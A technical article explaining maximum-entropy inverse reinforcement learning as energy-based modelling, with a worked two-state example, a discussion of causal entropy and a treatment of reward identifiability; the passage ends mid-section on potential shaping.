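# Energy-based models, score matching and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: what a reward learned from demonstrations says about the expert's policy

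## Demonstrations, rewards and energies: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step an agent takes, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL instead starts from demonstrations by an expert, who may be a human operator or an existing control program, and looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, trace the idea to control theory and date its popularity in reinforcement learning to 2000. IRL is useful because rewards are hard to write down. Showing a robot how to open a drawer is usually easier than writing a formula that scores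 drawer-opening. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues also warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that an optimiser can exploit a flawed formula in ways nobody wanted.

Energy-based models come from statistical physics. They describe a probability distribution by assigning each possible outcome an energy, a number that is low for likely outcomes and high for unlikely ones. They apply to inverse reinforcement learning if we assume that the expert seeks reward but also keeps their choices as random as the reward allows. Demonstrations by such an expert are samples from an energy-based model, so techniques for fitting these models can also be used to learn rewards. However, more than one energy describes the same expert, and most of these energies are not the reward.

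### States, actions and occupancy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite even if the process never ends. Some formulations instead use a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and no discount. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

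A policy and a transition rule together determine how often the agent visits each state and action. The occupancy measure records this, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes ρ sum to one, so it is a probability distribution over state–action pairs. In *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, Liu, He and colleagues (2020) omit the factor from their definition and restore it when they need a distribution. They also write the measure as ρ(s,a) = π(a|s)ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s. Dividing ρ(s,a) by ρ(s) therefore recovers the policy in every state the agent visits. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) uses this correspondence to switch between policies and occupancy measures.

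An example small enough to solve by hand has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" always keeps the agent where it is, and "go" always moves it to the other state. The reward for each step depends only on the state in which the step begins, and is 0 for A and log 16, or about 2.77, for B (logarithms here are natural). The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in B with probability 0.8.

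### What cloning returns and what IRL returns

Suppose an observer does not know these payoffs but has a record of 1,000 steps by an expert. The expert was in B for 800 steps, staying 640 times and going 160 times, and in A for 200 steps, staying 40 times and going 160 times.

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to such a record by supervised learning. In the standard form, given in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), the fitted policy maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. With two states and two actions, the solution is the observed action frequencies in each state. The cloned policy goes from A with probability 160/200 = 0.8 and stays in B with probability 640/800 = 0.8. Cloning needs no reward and no model of what the actions do, and it returns only a policy.

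IRL returns a reward. Getting a policy from that reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which in turn requires a model of the environment or the chance to experiment in it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert behaves that way.

The extra work of learning a reward is useful when the dynamics change. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" now switches the state and "go" keeps it. The cloned policy still prefers "go" in A and "stay" in B, so after its first step it is in B only a fifth of the time. An agent that had learned the reward, 0 in A and 2.77 in B, could plan again under the new dynamics and return to being in B four steps out of five. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe the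 same trade-off in general terms: learning the reward takes more work, but the reward transfers to new dynamics, while a learned policy remains tied to the dynamics of the demonstrations.

Even when nothing changes, cloning also suffers from compounding error. A small mistake takes the cloned policy to a state slightly unlike those in the record, where it is less reliable and makes further mistakes. In the classic analysis, the loss of reward can grow with the square of the horizon H. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss reduces this to linear growth when the expert is deterministic and follows one fixed policy at every step. With continuous actions, the loss can be much larger. Lazzati and colleagues construct an environment with smooth, deterministic dynamics in which a cloning error of size ε reduces the reward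 by on the order of 2^H·ε. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth, so IRL cannot avoid it either without access to the environment. In the two-state example the problem hardly arises, because any reasonable record covers both states.

### The entropy bonus

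An agent that maximised only reward would always go to B and stay there. The recorded expert did the opposite on one step in five. The standard approach is to change the assumed objective so that some randomness is optimal, though one could also treat those steps as errors.

Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how random the policy is in a given state. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when it chooses between two with equal probability. A maximum-entropy optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward plus α times the policy's entropy at each state visited, where the constant α is called the temperature. Doubling both the reward and α does not change the optimal policy, so α only sets the unit in which reward is measured. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, describe the aim of such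 policies as learning all the ways of performing a task, whereas a conventional policy learns only the best one.

Two functions describe what such an agent can expect. The soft value V(s) is the expected future reward plus entropy bonus from state s onward. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent has already committed to action a for the current step. It consists of the immediate reward and the discounted soft value of wherever the agent lands:

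Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here E[·] is the average over next states s′. What remains is the choice at state s itself. The agent picks probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) (Q(s,a) − α log p(a)),

in which the first term is expected reward to come and the second is the entropy bonus. To find the maximum, define

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The definition of V makes the probabilities π(a|s) add up to one. It also gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s). Substituting that into the agent's objective turns it into

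V(s) − α Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a|s)).

The sum in this expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and π, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore p = π, and the best achievable value is V(s). With continuous actions, the sums become integrals and π becomes a density.

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations, called "soft" because α log Σ exp(Q/α) is a smoothed maximum. As α shrinks to zero, this expression approaches the largest Q value, and the equations become those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each equation refers to the other, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, repeated substitution from a bounded initial guess converges to one.

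Two rearrangements matter for everything that follows. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage, equals α log π(a|s). And the reward comes out of the Q-function as

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

For the two-state example take α = 1 and write x for exp V(A) and y for exp V(B). From A, staying is worth half of V(A) and going is worth half of V(B), and exponentiating a half turns into a square root:

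x = √x + √y

From B the same two options are open (in the other order) with an extra log 16, so

y = 16(√x + √y) = 16x.

Hence √y = 4√x, the first equation becomes x = 5√x, and the solution is x = 25 and y = 400. The expert goes with probability √400/25 = 20/25 = 0.8 in A and stays with probability 16 × 20/400 = 0.8 in B, which match the frequencies in the record. Repeated substitution converges to the same solution. Starting from V = 0 in both states, the successive values of exp V(A) are 2, 7.07, 13.3, 18.2 and 21.3, approaching 25. After the first round, each round halves the remaining gap in V(A) because γ is one half.

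The expert also trades reward for randomness. V(B) is log 400 = 5.99, of which 4.99 is expected reward and 1.00 is entropy bonus. A pure reward maximiser starting in B would collect 5.55, so the expert gives up 0.55 in reward to gain 1.00 in entropy.

The expert's next state is B with probability 0.8, whichever state it is in. It also starts in B with probability 0.8, so it spends 0.8 of its time there, with or without discounting. The occupancy measure is 0.64 for staying in B, 0.16 for going from B to A, 0.16 for going from A to B and 0.04 for staying in A.

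### Energies and partition functions

An energy-based model of an outcome x has the form

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(x)) over all outcomes.

A Boltzmann distribution has the form p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where E is the energy and Z is the partition function. An outcome with one unit less energy than another is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Adding a constant to every energy leaves the distribution unchanged, because exp(−E(x)) and Z scale by the same factor. Any distribution that is nowhere zero can be written in this form by setting E(x) = −log p(x), which gives Z = 1. The form is useful because a modeller can choose E freely, for example as the output of a neural network, without ensuring that the probabilities sum to 1.

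Z can be hard to compute. For four outcomes it is a sum of four terms, but for images or robot movements it is a sum or integral over too many possibilities for any computer to enumerate. Finn and colleagues note that a common way to estimate it is to sample from the model repeatedly during training. Score matching avoids the problem by fitting the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, which does not depend on Z.

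A model can also be conditional, with an energy E(x,y) for an outcome y given a circumstance x. Each circumstance then has its own partition function Z(x), so adding any function of x to the energy changes none of the probabilities. Dai and Du stress that the same energy function represents different distributions depending on what the partition function sums over.

The maximum-entropy optimal policy is a conditional model of this kind. The circumstance is the state, the outcome is the action, the energy is −Q(s,a)/α, and V(s)/α is the logarithm of the partition function. In the example, 25 and 400 are the partition functions of the two states. Using the negative soft advantage −(Q(s,a) − V(s))/α as the energy gives the same policy, with a partition function of 1 in every state.

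### Three energies for one expert

Papers on learning from demonstrations apply the word "energy", and often the word "reward" too, to three different quantities.

In maximum-entropy IRL, the energy belongs to a whole trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and equals the negative of the reward summed along it. Finn and colleagues write it as a total cost, where cost is negative reward. The sum is essential because predicting behaviour requires accounting for where each step leads as well as its immediate reward. Treating the one-step reward as a negative energy over state–action pairs would give each action in B a probability of 16/34 = 0.47 and each action in A a probability of 0.03, whereas the expert's probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

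Other methods fit an energy to the expert's choice of action in each state. If the expert is maximum-entropy optimal, this energy is the negative soft advantage divided by α, up to a function of the state. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) learn such an energy for robot control in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*. They call it a recovered reward, although their analysis shows that it ranks actions within a state but does not determine how states compare.

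The remaining option is to model how often the expert visits particular states, state-action pairs or transitions. Liu and colleagues fit an energy E to the expert's normalised occupancy measure ρ, so that E(s,a) is −log ρ(s,a) up to a constant, and then use −E as a substitute reward for reinforcement learning. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020) uses an energy for the occupancy of states alone, and *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) uses one for the density of the expert's state-to-state transitions.

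In the two-state example, all three quantities are known exactly. The table lists them with the sign of a reward, so the energies are the negatives of these numbers.

| State and action | Reward r | log π(a\|s) | log ρ(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −1.61 | −3.22 |
| A, go | 0 | −0.22 | −1.83 |
| B, stay | 2.77 | −0.22 | −0.45 |
| B, go | 2.77 | −1.61 | −1.83 |

Pairs that have equal values in one column can differ in another. Staying in A and going from A have the same reward, but their log π differs by 1.39. Someone who mistook log π for the reward would conclude that the expert likes leaving A in itself, when it leaves only for the reward in B. Going from A and staying in B have the same log π but very different rewards. Going from A and going from B have the same log ρ, although going from A earns nothing and is the expert's usual choice, while going from B earns 2.77 and is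 the exception.

Simple formulas connect the columns. The soft Bellman equations give

α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

For going from B, the soft advantage is 2.77 + 1.61 − 5.99 = −1.61. It therefore depends on the agent's future through V. Recovering the reward from log π would require V, which the policy does not determine, so many rewards can produce the same policy. Dai and Du make the corresponding point about methods that learn the policy's energy, where the reward follows from the energy only through the soft Bellman equation.

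The occupancy measure adds information about the past:

log ρ(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log ρ(s).

For going from B, log ρ(s, a) is −1.61 − 0.22 = −1.83. Unlike the reward and the policy, the term log ρ(s) depends on where the agent starts. If the same expert always started in A, its share of discounted time in B would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Then log ρ(s, a) would fall from −0.45 to −1.14 for staying in B and rise from −1.83 to −0.73 for going from A. The two pairs would swap places in the ranking, even though the expert's reward and policy would be unchanged.

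What a method's output can be used for therefore depends on which of the three quantities it learns, and the output's name is not a reliable guide to which one that is. An energy that matches −log π is enough to choose among actions in a state under the original dynamics. Replanning after the dynamics change requires the reward itself, or at least a reward that leads to the same behaviour under the new dynamics.

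## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as an energy-based model of trajectories

Researchers began to treat the reward of a whole trajectory as a negative energy to fix an earlier method, feature matching. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane.

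### Matching feature counts

Because this reward is linear, a policy's expected reward depends on the policy only through its feature counts, the expected discounted sums of the features:

E[Σ γ^t r(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

A policy with the same feature counts as the expert therefore has the same expected reward, whatever w is. If the counts differ by at most ε, the expected rewards also differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1. A learner can thus match the expert's performance without learning the expert's reward weights.

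Abbeel and Ng do this with a list of policies. In each round, their algorithm picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The final agent draws one policy from the list at the start and follows it throughout. The weights the algorithm finds may differ from the expert's.

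In the two-state example, let the only feature be 1 in B and 0 in A. The expert's count is its share of discounted time in B, 0.8. Suppose the algorithm starts from an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step, whose count is 0.65. The expert does better than this agent if B is good, so the algorithm adds the policy of always heading for B, with a count of 0.9. A mixture of 40% coin-tossing and 60% always heading for B matches the expert's count of 0.8.

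Many other policies match too. An agent that never moves has a count of 0.8, because it starts in B with probability 0.8 and remains there. So does an agent that always leaves A and stays in B three times out of four. If p and q are the probabilities of heading for B from A and from B, the expert has p = q = 0.8, and every policy with 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.8 matches the expert's count.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that both steps of the method are ambiguous. A policy can be optimal for many rewards (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal). Many policies also share the same feature counts, and feature matching gives no rule for choosing among them.

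### The distribution of highest entropy

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the feature counts.

The derivation is simplest with deterministic transitions, a fixed start state, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Write f(τ) for the sum of the features along a trajectory τ, and f_E for the expert's average. The task is to maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f_E and Σ p(τ) = 1. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and λ to the other one, and set the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero:

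−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

The solution is

p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

The multipliers θ are the weights of the reward r = θ·φ, and θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, or return. This distribution is therefore an energy-based model of trajectories, with the negative return as its energy and a temperature of 1.

This p has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same feature counts. For any other such distribution q, −Σ q log p equals log Z − θ·f_E, which is also the entropy of p. The entropy of p therefore exceeds that of q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q log(q/p).

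### The gradient and the planning problem inside it

In practice a learner finds θ by maximum likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f_E − log Z(θ).

Differentiating log Z gives Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))/Z, which is the model's own expected feature count. So

∇L(θ) = f_E − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the model does, the learner raises that feature's weight. At the maximum the counts agree, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same distribution. L is also concave, because its second derivative is minus the covariance of the feature counts, so gradient ascent cannot stop at a false peak.

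The expensive part is the model's count, which is an average over all trajectories. Even the two-state example has about a million of them after 20 steps. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end. With Z(s) for the sum of exp(return) over all continuations from s, and s′ for the state to which action a leads,

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s)) Z(s′), summed over actions a.

The logarithm of this recursion is the soft Bellman recursion, and log Z(s) is the soft value V(s). (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies V with McFadden's social surplus function from discrete choice theory.) The ratios of these sums give action probabilities, and a forward pass then computes how often the resulting policy visits each state.

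Each gradient step thus requires solving a full planning problem for the current reward estimate. Finn and colleagues note that this exact computation is practical only in small, discrete environments and impossible where the dynamics are unknown, which is why later methods train a sampler instead of planning.

Discounting requires an amendment. If the return is discounted, exp(return)/Z no longer describes a maximum-entropy optimal expert. With the true reward in the two-state example, that formula puts the agent in B with probability 0.80 after one step, 0.67 after two and 0.59 after three. The probability drifts towards one half because a later visit to B adds less to the return. The real expert plans afresh at every step and heads for B with probability 0.8 each time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the gradient by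 changing the objective. They weight the log-probability of each action by γ^t. With deterministic transitions the soft values then cancel from one step to the next, leaving

Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s_0).

Here V(s_0) replaces log Z. The left-hand side is no longer the logarithm of a proper probability, but its gradient is still the expert's counts minus the model's, with both now discounted. The model is the maximum-entropy optimal policy for the current θ.

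### One step in the two-state example

Let the reward be θ in B and 0 in A, and start the learner at θ = 0. Every trajectory then has the same reward, so the model gives each of the two options probability 0.5 at every step. The start state accounts for half of the discounted time and is B with probability 0.8. The later steps account for the other half and are in B with probability 0.5, so the model's share of time in B is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.65 = +0.15, so θ should rise.

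Solving the soft Bellman equations for a general θ, in the same way as for log 16, shows that the model heads for B from either state with probability

σ = exp(θ/2) / (1 + exp(θ/2)).

The gradient is therefore 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.5σ) = 0.4 − 0.5σ. With a step size of 10, θ moves from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.10, 2.40 and 2.56, while the gradient shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. The gradient reaches zero when σ = 0.8, which means exp(θ/2) = 4 and θ = log 16. The learner recovers the true reward, but only because the single feature rules out rewards of any other form.

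### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as states. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns. The data came from 25 drivers over 12 weeks.

On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, narrowly ahead of the best rival method at 77.7%. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The gap was wider in the probability assigned to the drivers' routes, with an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91, so a typical route was nearly three times as likely under the trajectory model. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of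 all possible ones, so even this first application approximated Z.

The rival model chose each turn with probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the ordinary optimal value after that turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and the first fork separates one of them from the other two, which split later. Both branches of the first fork have the same Q*, so the rival model gives the lone route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The trajectory model gives each route 1/3. The soft value produces this result because it is log 2 higher for a branch that leads to two equally good routes than for a branch that leads to one.

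### When transitions are random

A driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Most environments are less obliging. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the weight of each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions:

p(τ) ≈ (1/Z) exp(θ·f(τ)) Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

They presented this as an approximation, valid if randomness has little effect on behaviour. The backward pass now averages Z over the possible next states. In logarithms,

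Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

whereas the soft Bellman equation has E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average exponential is never below the average, and the two are equal only if the next value is certain.

The difference can be large. A gamble with a 1% chance of a prize worth 10, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.1. Under the trajectory model it is worth log(0.01·e^10 + 0.99) = 5.40, which is more than a sure payoff of 1. The table shows how often each outcome occurs when an agent chooses between the two, first under the trajectory model and then for a maximum-entropy optimal agent with the same rewards.

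| Outcome | Trajectory model | Maximum-entropy optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win 10 | 98.3% | 0.3% |
| Gamble and win nothing | 0.4% | 28.6% |
| Take the sure 1 | 1.2% | 71.1% |

No agent could produce the middle column, since nobody can win this gamble more than 1% of the time. Gleave and Toyer make the general point that a trajectory including a transition of probability ε can never have a probability above ε under a real policy, but the formula can assign it any probability if its return is high enough. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the modelled agent as "paying" to ignore the randomness of the world. The penalty for an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. For a win here the penalty is 4.61, which the prize of 10 easily outweighs.

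Lowering the temperature makes this problem worse. With temperature α, the backup becomes α log E[exp(V/α)], which values the gamble at 0.17 when α = 10 and at 9.54 when α = 0.1. As the assumed expert approaches pure reward maximisation, the model increasingly treats it as able to choose the outcomes of random events.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the same error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the maximum-entropy optimal agent in the table is the expert, and the learner knows everything except the value of the prize. The expert wins in 0.29% of trials. The trajectory model's likelihood gradient is zero when its win rate is also 0.29%, which happens at a prize value of 0.07 rather than the true value of 10. According to the formula, an expert who valued the prize at 10 would almost always win it.

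Even discounting can cause this problem. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) obtains the discounted objective by giving the agent a probability of 1 − γ, at each step, of moving to a final state with no reward. This makes the transitions in the two-state example random, and the trajectory formula no longer gives a probability distribution. Each step in B multiplies a trajectory's weight by 16 for the reward and by 1/2 for the probability of continuing, so staying in B for n steps has weight 8^n, and Z is infinite.

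The same optimism appears wherever researchers formulate control as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that this optimism can lead an agent to take extreme risks for any non-zero chance of a high reward, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists it as a known challenge.

The formula with transition factors causes no error when the function in the exponent is log π(a|s) instead of a reward, because the product is then the probability of the trajectory under π, and Z is 1. *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) uses the formula with a learned function that recovers the expert's soft advantage at the optimum of training. It is a mistake to interpret that function as the reward in an environment with random transitions.

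### Maximum causal entropy

The repair by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010 starts from what an agent can know. When it picks an action, it has seen the past but not the outcomes of later transitions. Causal entropy measures only the uncertainty of each action given what the agent has seen so far. If the policy depends on the current state alone, it is

H(π) = E[−Σ log π(a_t|s_t)],

with a factor γ^t in each term if rewards are discounted. This is the entropy bonus in the maximum-entropy objective. The entropy of the whole trajectory contains further terms for the randomness of the transitions. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising the full entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain, and possibly risky, outcomes.

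The new problem is to maximise causal entropy subject to the expert's feature counts, with the transition probabilities held at their true values. Its solution is the maximum-entropy optimal policy for the reward θ·φ, with E[V(s′)] in the backup. Only one line of the algorithm changes, in the backward pass, which now averages log Z instead of taking the logarithm of an average of Z. With this change, the gamble is again worth 0.1. The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's.

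Both models maximise expected return minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour of an agent that acts at random. The trajectory model optimises over all distributions of trajectories, including those that would require changing the environment's transition probabilities. Maximum causal entropy corrects this by allowing only the distributions that some policy can produce.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on a simulated chase in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid and their moves often fail. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. Each agent followed an ordinary optimal policy for a randomly drawn planning horizon, rather than a maximum-entropy optimal policy, so the test was not built to favour the causal model.

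Like the original problem, the repaired one has a dual form, in which the multipliers become the unknowns:

minimise over θ the maximum over π of H(π) + θ·(f_π − f_E)

Here f_π is the feature count of policy π. The inner maximum is a planning problem for the reward θ·φ. Gleave and Toyer note that constrained entropy maximisation is generally not convex in the action probabilities, but soft value iteration solves the inner problem exactly. The outer problem is convex because the expression is linear in θ for any fixed policy, and the maximum of a family of linear functions is convex. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the outer problem remains convex with random transitions and a finite number of demonstrations, whereas fitting the reward by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions is then generally nonconvex.

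For the two-state example, the function to minimise is

g(θ) = 2 log(1 + exp(θ/2)) − 0.8θ.

The objective falls from 1.39 at θ = 0 to a minimum of 1.00 at θ = log 16, then rises again. At the minimum the feature term is zero, so the objective equals the expert's entropy bonus of 1.00. The other policies that match the expert's count of 0.8 all have lower entropy. The agent that never moves has an entropy of 0, and the one that always leaves A and stays in B three times out of four has 0.90.

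### What the entropy principle justifies

Ziebart and colleagues proved that, among all ways of predicting the agent's actions from what has happened so far, the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviours with the given feature counts. Log loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the action that occurs. In the two-state example, the fitted policy's loss is 0.50 per step, weighted by discounted time, whether the data come from the expert, the agent that never moves, or any other policy with a count of 0.8.

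The prediction can be wrong even though the theorem holds. An observer who knew that an agent never moves would predict its behavior with no loss. But a learner given only the agent's feature count will infer a reward of log 16 for B, even though the agent may have no preference for B. The full record would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that the agent leaves A four times out of five when in fact it never leaves.

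This may not matter much for forecasting. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) presents the principle as a way to predict human behaviour from a small number of examples, and a worst-case guarantee suits that purpose. Inferring what the expert wants requires the further assumption that the expert trades reward against entropy as the model describes. The entropy principle provides no evidence for that assumption, and people often choose in other ways.

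The principle also depends on which entropy the modeller chooses and how they list the actions. Shannon's entropy gives the exponential form, and Dai and Du show that other entropies lead to other families, some with heavier tails. If a map of the three equally good routes recorded the lone route as two parallel lanes, the model would count four routes and give that road a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, though no driver's preferences had changed.

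When the reward is a neural network, there are no fixed features whose counts the model must match. Gleave and Toyer observe that such models lose the feature-matching justification but still appear to work well in practice. The method is still maximum likelihood under an assumed model of the expert, but its support has to come from experiments. In one encouraging early experiment, Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function from five simulated helicopter flights by a deliberately noisy controller. The optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost.

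Entropy plays a smaller role in selecting the policy as the features become richer. If there is a feature for every state–action pair, the feature counts are the occupancy measure, so the data determine the policy in the states the expert visits. The assumption of maximum-entropy optimality is then needed only to convert that policy into a reward.

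## Which rewards produce the same policy

The learner that recovered log 16 relied on a single feature. If the reward can be any function of state and action, many rewards fit the expert's policy, even when the learner has the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a record long enough to determine that policy exactly. These rewards can lead to very different behaviour once the environment changes.

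### Experts who only maximise reward

Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that infinitely many rewards can make the same policy optimal. No demonstration can rule out a constant reward, because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Write R for the vector of rewards, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy π, and P_a for the same matrix when the agent always takes action a. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

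(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R holds the value of each state under π, so the condition says that no single departure from π leads, on average, to a better next state.

In the two-state example, the policy of always heading for B gives B a value of 2R(B) and A a value of R(A) + R(B), so the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Even unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert who follows this policy therefore show only that B's reward is at least as high as A's. They are consistent with a difference of 2.77, one millionth or zero.

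Amin and Singh split this ambiguity into parts. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the optimal policies in any environment. They treat such rewards as the same reward in different units, and prove that no other pair of state rewards has the same optimal policies in every environment. A constant reward also fits the results of every experiment. All remaining ambiguity comes from observing the expert in too few environments, and an experimenter who can choose the environments can remove it.

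Suppose a third state C has a reward between those of A and B. The experimenter can offer a choice between C for certain and a gamble between A and B, with the same future in every case, and adjust the odds until the expert switches. Each choice can halve the range in which C's reward must lie. Amin and Singh prove that, with a free choice of transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough. If the experimenter has only a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

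### One free number per state

An expert who also values entropy gives away more in a single environment, because the frequencies of its choices measure how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. Let π give every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of states. Then exactly one reward makes π the maximum-entropy optimal policy with soft value v:

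r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Rearranging the soft Bellman equations proves one direction, that any reward for which π is maximum-entropy optimal has this form, with v = V.

For the other direction, build r from an arbitrary v and let V be the soft value that r actually produces. We need V = v. Write g = (V − v)/α. Substituting r into the equation V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) leaves

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

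The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it lies between exp(γ min g) and exp(γ max g). At the state where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. Similarly, at the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the optimal policy is π.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state.

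In the two-state example, the free numbers are v(A) and v(B). Raising both by the same amount c adds c/2 to every reward, which doesn't change the agent's choices. (It would if the agent could end the process, because a bonus for every step is a reason to continue.) The ambiguity that matters is the gap d = v(B) − v(A). All three rewards in this table give the expert's policy exactly.

| Reward | v(A), v(B) | d | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go |
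|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.22, 5.99 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| log π | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Reversed values | 5.99, 3.22 | −2.77 | 1.39 | 4.16 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

The last row describes an agent that has better prospects in A than in B. It leaves A four times out of five because leaving itself earns a reward of 4.16. Nothing in the record distinguishes it from an agent that leaves A to reach B.

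### Potential shaping

The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] has a longer history in reinforcement learning, where engineers add bonuses to a reward to speed up training. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one family of bonuses is always safe. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of states. Along a trajectory these additions telescope:

Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = −Φ(s_0)

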